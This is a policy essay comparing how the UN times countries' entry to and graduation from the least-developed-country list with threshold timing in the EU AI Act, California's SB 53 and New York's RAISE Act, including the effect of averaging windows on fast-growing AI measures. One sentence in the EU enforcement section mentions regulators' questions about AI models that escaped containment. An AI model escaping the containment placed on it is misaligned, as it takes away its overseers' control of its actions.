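These are the thresholds of the latest review, in 2024.

| | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
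| Vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |
| Criteria a country must meet | All three | Two, or income alone if it reaches $3,918 |
| Reviews it must pass | One | Two in a row |
| Start of the new status | At once | After a preparatory period |
| Government's consent | Required | Not required |

The Committee says the differences between the two columns are intentional and meant to "avoid frequent movements in and out of the category" when a country's figures fluctuate. The second review and the long process after it are also meant to reduce the risk of premature exits and give countries and their partners time to adapt.

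The income thresholds are based on limits that the World Bank raises with world inflation, so they don't get stricter every year as fixed dollar amounts do. The entry threshold is the three-year average of the Bank's limits for low-income countries, (1,045 + 1,085 + 1,135) / 3 = $1,088, and the exit threshold is 20% higher. The thresholds for the two indices have been fixed since 2014. Before that, they depended on how other countries scored, as the EU's test for product graduation still does.

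The number of criteria matters at least as much as the gap between the thresholds. Mauritania's average income was $1,797 in the 2024 review, 65% above the entry threshold, so it could not join the list today. It remains on the list because it fails the exit tests for human assets and vulnerability. Rwanda's income of $843 is low enough for entry, but it met the exit criteria for the first time in 2024 because it passed the human assets and vulnerability tests. Its human assets score was 66.8, less than a point above the exit threshold, so it could fail the second review in 2027.

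### Two reviews with separate data

One exceptional year is very unlikely to push a country off the list. The Committee averages income over the latest three years, and its reviews are also three years apart, so the two reviews a country must pass use different years. The 2024 review used 2020–2022, and the 2027 review should use 2023–2025. A country with a normal income of $1,200 would need $1,518 in a single boom year to lift its average to the exit threshold. Even then, it would fail the income test at the next review, because the boom year would no longer count. A rolling average like the Federal Reserve's offers less protection, because each quarter counts in four successive results.

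Exchange rates need separate treatment because a currency can lose a third of its value in a few months without people becoming a third poorer. The UN converts each year's income into dollars at the average exchange rate for that year and the two before it, adjusted for inflation. If a currency loses 30% against the dollar and prices stay the same, income at the market rate falls by 30%. At the averaged rate, it falls by 12.5% in the first year, and the three-year average of income falls by about 4%. Exchange rates from 2021 and 2022 will still affect the figures for the 2027 review, so the reviews overlap slightly.

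### The shortest route and three real ones

After the second review, the Committee can recommend that a country graduate, the UN's term for leaving the list. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body made up of member governments, then endorses the recommendation, and the General Assembly sets the date. The standard preparatory period is three years, and the Committee can recommend up to five. During that time, the country keeps its benefits and negotiates with donors and trading partners over what will replace them.

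After a country graduates, it goes through a "smooth transition". The Assembly asks the country's partners to phase out their support gradually, but most decide for themselves how long to continue it. The Committee monitors the country for another seven to nine years.

The next table compares the shortest possible route off the list with the routes of the three countries that were due to leave on 24 November 2026. The dates for Nepal come from the *Country profile* (2025) published by the UN's economic department, UN DESA.

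| Step | Shortest route | Laos | Bangladesh | Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review passed | Year 0 | 2018 | 2018 | 2015 |
| Committee recommends graduation | Year 3 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Original graduation date | Late in year 6 | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Date as of December 2026 | Late in year 6 | November 2026 | November 2029 | November 2029 |
| Time from first review to graduation | 6½ years | 8½ years | 11½ years | 14½ years |

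Because of the pandemic, all three countries received five years to prepare instead of three. Nepal had already been delayed by three years. It qualified in 2015 and 2018, but the Committee did not recommend it for removal from the list until it had passed a third review. eKantipur's *Nepal asks for 3 more years to upgrade to developing country status* (2026) therefore counts the latest delay as Nepal's second.

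Even the shortest route takes longer than the table shows, because the income figures are already old when the Committee uses them. If a country's income had risen permanently above the exit threshold at the start of 2020, it would have passed its first review in 2024 and could leave in late 2030, almost 11 years after the rise. If the rise had come a year later and the 2020–2022 average had fallen just short, the country could leave in late 2033, almost 13 years after the rise.

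### What happened on 24 November 2026

Only Laos left the list. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) confirmed the date, and its members congratulated Laos six days later. In a joint article, a Lao deputy foreign minister and the UN's representative in the country wrote that Laos met all three criteria in 2021 and has continued to meet them (quoted in Xinhua, *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress*, 2026).

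Bangladesh asked for three more years before leaving the list on 18 February, the day after its new government took office, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation*. Bangladesh used a procedure for countries that suffer a crisis while preparing to leave the list. The Committee assesses the crisis, ECOSOC considers the assessment, and the General Assembly decides. Nepal made the same request in May.

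The Committee found that Bangladesh exceeded all three thresholds "by a significant margin" and had a very low risk of falling below them, according to the Financial Express' *Bangladesh's LDC graduation likely to be deferred* (2026). LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy, gives the updated figures as an income of $2,921, against an exit threshold of $1,346, and index scores of 79.4 for human assets and 23.7 for vulnerability. But the Committee accepted that the conflict in the Middle East and uncertainty over energy and trade could disrupt the country's preparations.

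Accounts differ on what the Committee recommended. Bangladesh's government announced that the Committee had taken a "positive position" on its request, and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wrote that the Committee had recommended three-year extensions for both Bangladesh and Nepal. But The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) is better evidence because it quotes the assessment, according to which "a shorter extension" would be more conducive to a sustainable graduation. According to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*, the Committee considered an extension for Nepal appropriate if the government tied it to a clear plan with deadlines.

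The General Assembly extended the preparatory period for Bangladesh and Nepal by the full three years, to 24 November 2029 (Xinhua, *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation*, 2026). The decision was unanimous, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026).

### Why a country that qualifies may not be ready

The criteria measure a country's development but not its dependence on the benefits it will lose. Bangladesh had the best vulnerability score of the 45 countries on the list in 2024, but its government projects that leaving would reduce its exports by $17.5 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council. *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024), by the UN Committee for Development Policy, gave Cambodia's successful use of tariff preferences as a reason for allowing it five years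 to prepare. Countries that have used the benefits most successfully may therefore need the most time to prepare for losing them.

The best argument for extensions is that a war or an energy crisis can begin in the last year of a country's preparations, even after the reviews have established that its progress is lasting. In the Solomon Islands, for example, pandemic border closures stopped the government from consulting people around the country and set its preparations back by two years, and the Assembly moved the country's graduation to December 2027.

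Nepal's figures also gave it a stronger case than Bangladesh. In the 2024 review its average income was $1,300, six dollars below the exit threshold, so it qualified only through the two indices. It passed on vulnerability by 2.3 points. Floods in August 2026 cost Nepal an estimated 4.3% of its GDP, according to a research group cited by The Himalayan Times. Disaster victims and unstable harvests both count towards the vulnerability index. If the floods raised Nepal's score above 32, it would need an income above the threshold to stay eligible to leave the list.

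Bangladesh's immediate loss would have been smaller than the projection suggests, because the EU's three-year transition would have preserved duty-free access to that market until late 2029. With the extension, access lasts until late 2032.

### A deadline that governments can negotiate

The objection to extensions is that governments come to expect them. The Committee observed that all five earlier extensions lasted three years, according to The Financial Express' *LDC graduation deferral decision due September* (2026). Bangladesh and Nepal bring the total to seven, compared with nine countries that have graduated. The crises ranged from a pandemic to a conflict in another region, and it would be surprising if each required exactly three years of extra preparation. Nepal's government had estimated that it needed at least two to two and a half years.

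One extension also seems to encourage the next. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026) reports that an official in the Nepali prime minister's office gave Bangladesh's request as one reason for Nepal's, along with pressure from business and the loss of trade preferences. Nepal's leaders would have found it difficult to explain to exporters why a richer neighbour was getting more time and Nepal was not.

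Politics influenced the timing of the requests as much as economic shocks did. In Bangladesh, business groups had campaigned for a delay throughout the previous year, and an interim government considered requesting one but decided against it, according to *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead* (Khatun, 2026). The elected government that replaced it made the request almost immediately. Nepal's request also came from a new government. Politicians who request a delay please exporters now, and if the country is still unprepared three years later, whoever is then in office has to deal with the consequences.

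A government that expects an extension has less reason to prepare. Bangladesh's five-year preparatory period began in 2021, but its strategy for a smooth transition dates from 2025, according to the United Nations. The pandemic and political upheaval explain part of the delay, but a government certain of losing its benefits in November 2026 would probably have wanted a strategy sooner.

The Committee recommended Tuvalu for graduation in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but ECOSOC has repeatedly put off a decision on both. Tuvalu's income of $6,830 is more than five times the exit threshold. Both are low-lying island states with extremely high vulnerability scores, and the Committee agrees that they need special help because of climate change. But it argues that this help should come from outside the category, and that keeping countries on the list long after they have stopped resembling its other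 members damages the category's credibility.

So the rule that a country can be removed without its consent has limited force. A country becomes eligible to leave through the reviews, but governments set the date, and they have rarely insisted on the original one when the country objected. A better procedure would match the length of each extension to the work that remains. The Committee's advice on Bangladesh and Nepal moved toward this, with a shorter period for one and a plan with deadlines for the other. The Assembly could also grant one year at a time and require evidence of progress before granting another, though exporters and investors would then be less certain of the final date.

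### Whether the second review prevents mistakes

Sixteen countries met the exit criteria in 2021, and by the 2024 review three of them no longer did. With almost one in five changing status within three years, a single review would be unreliable, at least in a period that included a pandemic. The Committee names two of the three, Zambia and Timor-Leste. The third must be Angola, which met only the ordinary income criterion in the 2024 review. It was still among the countries preparing to graduate early that year, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations.

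Myanmar belongs with these cases, although its figures still qualify. The table shows what kept each country on the list.

| Country | Reviews passed | What went wrong | What kept it on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | One | Income fell to $1,113 | The second review |
| Timor-Leste | At least two | Human assets score fell to 65.6 | The Committee's judgement |
| Myanmar | Three | Military takeover in 2021 | The Committee's judgement |
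| Angola | At least two | Income of $2,027, too low to qualify alone | The grace period |

Zambia is the only country in the table that the two-review rule itself protected. It first qualified in 2021, along with Cambodia, the Comoros, Djibouti and Senegal, according to Social Watch's *LDCs and Their “Graduation”*. Its income then fell, and in 2024 it met only the human assets threshold. If one review had been enough, Zambia could have been leaving the list around the time it was trying to restructure its debts.

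Zambia would also have been unable to return to the list. Its income of $1,113 was slightly above the entry threshold for income, and its human assets score of 71.4 was far above the threshold for human assets. Even if its income had halved, it could not have rejoined unless its health and education had also deteriorated badly. The strict entry rule keeps countries from repeatedly joining and leaving the list, but it makes a mistaken exit almost permanent, so the UN has good reason to be slow to remove countries.

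Timor-Leste qualified at successive reviews, but the Committee twice declined to recommend removing the country from the list because it doubted that the progress would last. Timor-Leste depends heavily on a petroleum fund and has very high rates of child stunting. In 2024 it missed the human assets threshold by only 0.4 points, just after the Committee had replaced two of the six indicators, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a real decline. The doubts about its economy were a better reason to wait.

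Myanmar passed all three criteria again in 2024, three years after the military takeover. The Committee found that the available data did not reflect the damage and that the earlier progress had probably been reversed. In this case, requiring a country to pass consecutive reviews gives false reassurance, because it can pass several using old data, and averaging brings in even older data. Only people who were free to consider evidence beyond the figures could stop the process.

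Angola had already passed two reviews and gained the Committee's approval. Its income later fell well below the $3,918 that would have let it qualify on income alone, and it failed on both indices. By 2025 it was no longer on the list of graduating countries in UN DESA (2025). The long grace period, and the Assembly's power to change the outcome before it ended, prevented a mistake that the reviews had not, which is a fair argument for flexible deadlines. However, the Assembly used the same power for Bangladesh when the Committee saw almost no risk of the country falling back.

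### No country has returned

Nine countries have graduated: Botswana in 1994, then Cabo Verde, the Maldives, Samoa, Equatorial Guinea, Vanuatu, Bhutan, São Tomé and Príncipe and, most recently, Laos. None has returned to the list, so by this measure the UN has eliminated oscillation.

The record is weaker evidence that every exit was right. To return to the list, a country that graduated and then became much poorer would have to meet all three entry criteria at once, and Zambia's figures show how unlikely that is. Its government would also have to agree. Zimbabwe met the entry criteria at five successive reviews from 2006 to 2018 and refused to join each time. Ghana and Papua New Guinea have also refused. In other cases, such as Cameroon in 1997, the Committee decided against adding a country because it thought the decline was temporary.

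Only nine countries have left the list in 55 years, and four of them have left since 2020, too recently for a slow decline to show up in the reviews. The next evidence on the two-review rule will come in 2027, when the Committee reassesses Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. All three qualified for the first time in 2024 without meeting the income criterion, and Uganda passed the human assets threshold by only 0.3 points.

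## How existing AI laws time their thresholds

A country needs at least six and a half years to leave the UN list, while the AI laws of the EU and California have almost no waiting periods in either direction. In the EU, a developer has two weeks to report that a model will cross the threshold, and the extra duties begin when the model crosses it. California uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer's status can change every January. Whether these laws need any of the four devices depends first on what they measure.

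### Measures that can fall and measures that can't

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Unlike most other AI measures, a given model's training compute can increase but not fall. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations will therefore stay above a threshold of 10²⁵ unless the threshold rises.

| Measure | Can it fall? | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
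| Compute used to train a model | No | – |
| A company's total past spending on training | No | – |
| Users | Yes | A competitor, or a new way of counting |
| Revenue | Yes | Lost customers or lower prices |
| Rank among competitors | Yes | A better model from someone else |
| Measured test performance | Yes | Harder questions, an update to the model, or chance |

An unchanged model drops down the ranking as better ones come out, and it rarely climbs back. A company, however, can regain the lead with its next model, so companies could often move in and out of the scope of a rule that applied to "the five leading developers".

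An estimate of training compute can fall, even though the compute itself can't. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) active at each step by the number of training examples and by six. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved.

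Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 16 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). The first method gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. The second method uses hardware records. If these show 5,000 chips running for 60 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree closely and differ by a factor of two at most. Averaging over time would not remove this kind of error. A regulator would have to specify which estimate counts, and Erben and colleagues recommend the one based on hardware.

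### The EU's two-week clock

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this comparison is hard to make, the act presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

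The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Providers usually learn that a model will meet the condition before it does. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance. Providers should therefore estimate the total training compute before the main run starts, and notify the Commission then if it will exceed the threshold.

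Suppose a provider commits on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and trains the model at a steady rate from 15 March to 15 July. The notification is due by 15 March. The model passes 10²⁵ operations a third of the way through training, around 25 April. Under the guidelines, the extra duties begin then, perhaps months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

A provider whose model finishes training just below the threshold has to keep counting operations, because the guidelines treat any later training by that provider as part of the development of the same model. If a model starts with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the provider adds 2 × 10²⁴ after release to improve its reasoning, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the duties begin while the model is already on the market.

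The act has no grace period for models that cross the threshold from now on, though it had one when the rules were introduced. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is a one-off, like the phase-in proposed for US banks' unrealised losses.

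### Ways out of the EU category

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because the European Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue until the Commission informs it that it has accepted the argument. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again, and the model may again be classified as posing systemic risks.

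The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must include new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027, the provider could first request a reassessment on 1 August. If the Commission then decided on 1 November to keep the designation, the provider could make its next request on 1 May 2028.

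The six-month minimum therefore applies only to requesting reassessment. Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to reassess and sets no deadline for its answer. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to release a platform that has spent a year below the threshold.

The AI Act's criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, also include measures that can fall, such as a model's number of users. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The annex presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It does not specify a period for counting them or a lower number at which the presumption ends. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a method for measuring reach. But in February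 2026 the Commission gave low priority to further rules on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Only providers of models that the Commission has designated on these criteria can request reassessment. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to providers whose models entered the category through the compute presumption. Such a model might be among the most advanced when its provider notifies the Commission and far behind two years later. Under the guidelines, the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" will rise over time, but a model's position is assessed at the time of notification. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, an obsolete model could stay in the category as long as it remains on the market.

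### A threshold under review

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first major revision of the AI Act, amended the law in July but kept the two-week and six-month periods in Article 52. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

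The level of the threshold is less settled. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, without amending the law. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

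Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for compute roughly doubling in that time.

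A moving threshold can change a model's status without any change in its compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would probably lose the presumption if the threshold rose to 10²⁶. The presumption would apply again if the Commission later lowered the threshold because developers had learned to build equally capable models with less compute. The study discusses this possibility but treats lowering the threshold as a last resort, since it would bring back many old models.

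One option in the study would set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. A model could leave the category but never return, because the threshold could only rise. But developers planning a run would not know which threshold would apply when they finished, and a company could influence its rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose its own large run.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These questions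 concern safety practices and incidents, so they do not yet show how the Commission will handle a model close to the threshold or a request to end a designation.

### Last year's revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a training compute threshold, which a developer can't drop back below, with a revenue threshold, which it can. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. These duties include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly sending the state a summary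 of the risks from models used inside the company.

A company that has trained one such model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another. Status as a large developer lasts one calendar year at a time. A developer whose revenue falls to $500 million or less stops being large on the following 1 January and keeps only the lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

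A developer's status can change faster through its affiliates than through its sales. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines affiliates as companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue could therefore become large by joining a corporate group with billions in revenue. The wording leaves some doubt about when the new status would begin. It would begin on the day of the takeover if the law counts current affiliates, or the next January if it counts only last year's.

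An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer. The California State Assembly says in its analysis that the final bill replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Changing the threshold requires a new law, so it is likely to change less often than the EU's could.

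New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and it now uses the same threshold of $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the preceding calendar year. Revenue in 2026 will determine which developers count as large when the duties begin. As in California, a developer whose revenue falls to $500 million or less stops counting as large at the start of the next year.

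The version that New York's legislature first passed would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Total past spending can't fall, so no company could have left that category by having a bad year. New York later followed California in using revenue instead, so a company can now move in and out of the category repeatedly.

### One developer over five years

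Suppose a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue is $450, $520, $480 and $900 million in four successive years, and was lower before that. The table shows whether it is a large frontier developer under the actual rule and under three alternatives: an exit threshold of $400 million (80% of the entry threshold, as in US securities reporting), an average of the two preceding years' revenue, and a rule that requires two consecutive years above the threshold to enter or below it to leave.

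| Year | Revenue that year | Actual rule | Exit below $400 million | Two-year average | Two years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 million | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | $520 million | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | $480 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | $900 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the actual rule, the developer changes status three times, and its status doesn't always match its revenue for the year. The full duties apply in year 3, when it earns $480 million, but not in year 4, when it earns $900 million. Averaging would keep the developer outside until year 5, because the two-year average in year 4 is (520 + 480) / 2 = $500 million, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Under the two-year rule, it could not enter before year 6.

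SB 53 has none of the alternatives in the table and no grace period for a developer that becomes large. Its only smoothing comes from measuring over a calendar year, which does not reduce swings from one year to the next.

A lower exit threshold is the best of the three alternatives for this developer, because it prevents the gap in year 4 without delaying entry. The drawback is that a company 4% below the entry threshold has full duties for another year. That seems a small burden, since the company had already written its safety framework. Dropping out may not reduce its work much, because it would need the framework again a year later and the EU's rules apply to its models whatever it earns. The gap would harm the public more than the extra year of duties would harm the company, because California could not require the company to keep to its framework during that year.

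The developer would have counted as large throughout if California had kept the $100 million threshold. But some developers will be near even a low threshold, and their revenue will fluctuate too.

### International proposals without a timetable

Two international proposals, as Uuk (2026) describes them in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, do not yet specify a measurement period, a way of leaving a category or a time to comply. One is a renewed EU effort to negotiate a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The other is an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed and an open letter urges European leaders to support.

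That omission would matter least for a treaty based on training compute, since a model that crossed the threshold would not fall back below it. Negotiators would still have to decide what happens to existing models when the threshold changes, and when deadlines start to run. In the EU, they start to run from the provider's own estimate of its compute. The letter reported by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Checking would be even harder for a treaty partner with less access to the developer.

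A treaty that sorted companies or countries by revenue, users or rank would need exit rules as well. Otherwise each government could apply its own, and the same company might be in a category in one country but not in another.

### Duties at once or time to comply

Immediate duties are easiest to justify for training compute thresholds, because developers can tell in advance that they will cross them. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before training starts, designs the model one to three months before, and commits the final resources in the last weeks before training. Training then takes another two to six months. A developer that begins preparing when it designs the model therefore has at least three months before training ends. With an extra grace period, the public could be using a powerful new model before its developer had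 to assess the risks.

The argument is weaker for new entrants and for models that cross the threshold after release. A company training its first very large model may need to hire security staff, set up incident reporting and find outside evaluators. The European Commission acknowledges that the market for evaluators is still developing, and has promised particular consideration for providers that had no model in the category before August 2025. This helps those providers but depends on the Commission's discretion. A short fixed period, like the four months ChatGPT had under the Digital Services Act after it was designated on user numbers, would be more predictable.

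A developer gets less warning from its revenue than from a training plan, and the least when its annual revenue only just exceeds the threshold. If the developer in the example earns its $520 million evenly through the year, it passes $500 million around 17 December and becomes large two weeks later. In the year it earns $900 million, it passes the threshold in July and has more than five months to prepare.

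Some duties need a longer delay than others. A company can report a serious incident from the first day, since most of the work is telling the regulator what happened. Writing a credible safety framework takes longer, and a rushed one could do more harm than a late one if the company has to follow it. SB 53 could give newly large developers until 31 March to publish a framework while applying its other duties from 1 January. The developer with $520 million would then have about three and a half months to write its framework instead of two weeks.

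## Which window lengths suit AI measures that double in months

California's SB 53 measures revenue over a calendar year, and the Digital Services Act averages user numbers over six months. Whether these periods are long depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. A twelve-month average is almost up to date for a quantity that doubles every ten years, but for one that doubles every four months, it includes readings from when the quantity was an eighth of its present size.

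### How fast AI measures grow

Estimated doubling times, the time a quantity takes to double, differ by a factor of ten between AI measures. The compute and chip figures below, including the 90% interval for compute, come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The task lengths come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's figures, and *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports those of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

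| Measure | Reported growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold a year (4 to 6) | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0) |
| Length of tasks that models complete, since 2023 | Doubles in 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.3 months (3.5 to 5.3) |
| Length of tasks that models complete, since 2024 | Doubles in 89 days | 2.9 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
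| Tokens processed for Google's API customers | 40% in three months | 6 months |
| Tokens passing through OpenRouter | 20-fold in about eight months | 1.9 months |
| Users of Google's Gemini app | 350 million in a year, to 1 billion | 19 months |

METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours, not to how long the model runs.

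Measured growth in AI use depends heavily on what a rule counts. Token counts grow much faster than user counts, probably because each user, or each program acting for one, uses more tokens. OpenRouter's figure may also overstate growth in total AI use, since some of its traffic could have come from customers who used to buy directly from developers.

These rates may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend on a training run has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Frontier developers should reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5-fold a year would fall to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6-fold, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

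Other evidence suggests faster growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses a general capability index, so it does not convert directly into doublings of task length. But if growth in task length sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months.

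The calculations below therefore use four months as the main case, with two and twelve months for comparison.

### The delay from averaging

Suppose a quantity now stands at x and doubles every d months, and a rule compares the threshold with its average over the last W months. The quantity was x × 2^(−s/d) at a point s months ago. Averaging this from s = 0 to s = W gives x × r, where

r = (1 − 2^(−W/d)) / ((W/d) × ln 2).

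The average reaches the threshold only when the quantity itself is 1/r times the threshold. The delay is the time the quantity takes to grow by that factor, which is −d × log₂ r months. With d = 4 and W = 12, for example, W/d is 3 and r is 0.875 / (3 × 0.693) = 0.42. The average then reaches the threshold 5.0 months after the quantity does, when the quantity is 2.4 times the threshold.

| Window | Delay, doubling in 2 months | Delay, doubling in 4 months | Delay, doubling in 12 months |
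|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 months (1.6-fold growth) | 1.4 months (1.3-fold) | 1.5 months (1.1-fold) |
| 6 months | 2.5 months (2.4-fold) | 2.7 months (1.6-fold) | 2.9 months (1.2-fold) |
| 12 months | 4.2 months (4.2-fold) | 5.0 months (2.4-fold) | 5.7 months (1.4-fold) |
| 36 months | 7.3 months (12-fold) | 10.6 months (6.3-fold) | 15.0 months (2.4-fold) |

Faster growth shortens the delay in months, because the latest readings dominate the average, but it leaves the quantity further above the threshold by the time the average crosses it. With a twelve-month average, a quantity that doubles every four months is detected about five months late, at 2.4 times the threshold, while one that doubles every twelve months is detected about six months late, at 1.4 times the threshold.

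When the average reaches the threshold, the quantity itself is already above it by a percentage that depends only on the ratio of the window to the doubling time. That percentage is 39% if the window is as long as the doubling time and 18% if it is half as long. A regulator can use this to choose a window without predicting every company's exact growth rate.

The formula assumes continuous measurement and steady growth throughout the window. Averaging a few spaced readings shortens the lag, because the newest reading carries a full share of the average. For a quantity that doubles every twelve months, an average of four quarter-end figures lags by 4.2 months instead of 5.7. Silicon Valley Bank, which was growing at roughly that pace, had a lag of just under four months.

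### Adding the other delays

Averaging is rarely the longest part of the delay. A rule with the Digital Services Act's periods would use a six-month average, reports every six months and a four-month grace period before the duties apply. If a measure doubles every four months, its average crosses the threshold 2.7 months after the measure itself does. Publication can take up to six more months, so the total delay, including the grace period, can reach 12.7 months. By then the measure is about nine times the threshold. If the average is equally likely to cross the threshold at any point between two reports, the mean wait for publication is three months, and the measure typically reaches about 5.4 times the threshold before the duties apply.

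| Design | Time | Growth, doubling in 4 months | Growth, doubling in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month average, half-yearly reports, four months' grace | Up to 12.7–12.9 months | 9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Three quarterly readings in a row | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Two annual readings in a row | 12 months | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| Three annual readings in a row | 24 months | 64-fold | 4-fold |

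The last three rows count only the time between the first and last qualifying readings. With annual readings, up to a year may pass before the first one, so three in a row can take 36 months, during which the measure grows 512-fold.

A platform that already has 45 million EU users cannot grow 64-fold, because the EU doesn't have enough people. The length of tasks a model can complete has no such ceiling, and a 64-fold rise would take a model from day-long tasks to tasks that take about three months. A category meant for models that do day-long tasks would then start to apply its duties to models that can do months of work.

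Each delay multiplies the growth allowed by the others. At a four-month doubling time, shortening the averaging window from six months to one cuts the delay by 2.2 months, and reporting monthly instead of half-yearly cuts it by up to five. With both changes, the total delay falls to 5.5 months, of which the unchanged grace period accounts for four, and the growth falls to 2.6-fold. Shortening only the averaging window would therefore leave most of the delay in place.

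### What noise remains

Fast growth by itself removes most of the risk that random swings will keep changing an entity's status. Suppose each reading has random error with a standard deviation of about 20%. Readings are then unreliable while the true value is within two standard deviations of the threshold, or roughly 70% to 144% of it. A quantity that doubles every four months passes through this range in about four months, and one that doubles every year takes nearly 13 months. One that grows 2% a year, as an established bank might, takes 37 years and needs protection from random swings for most of that time.

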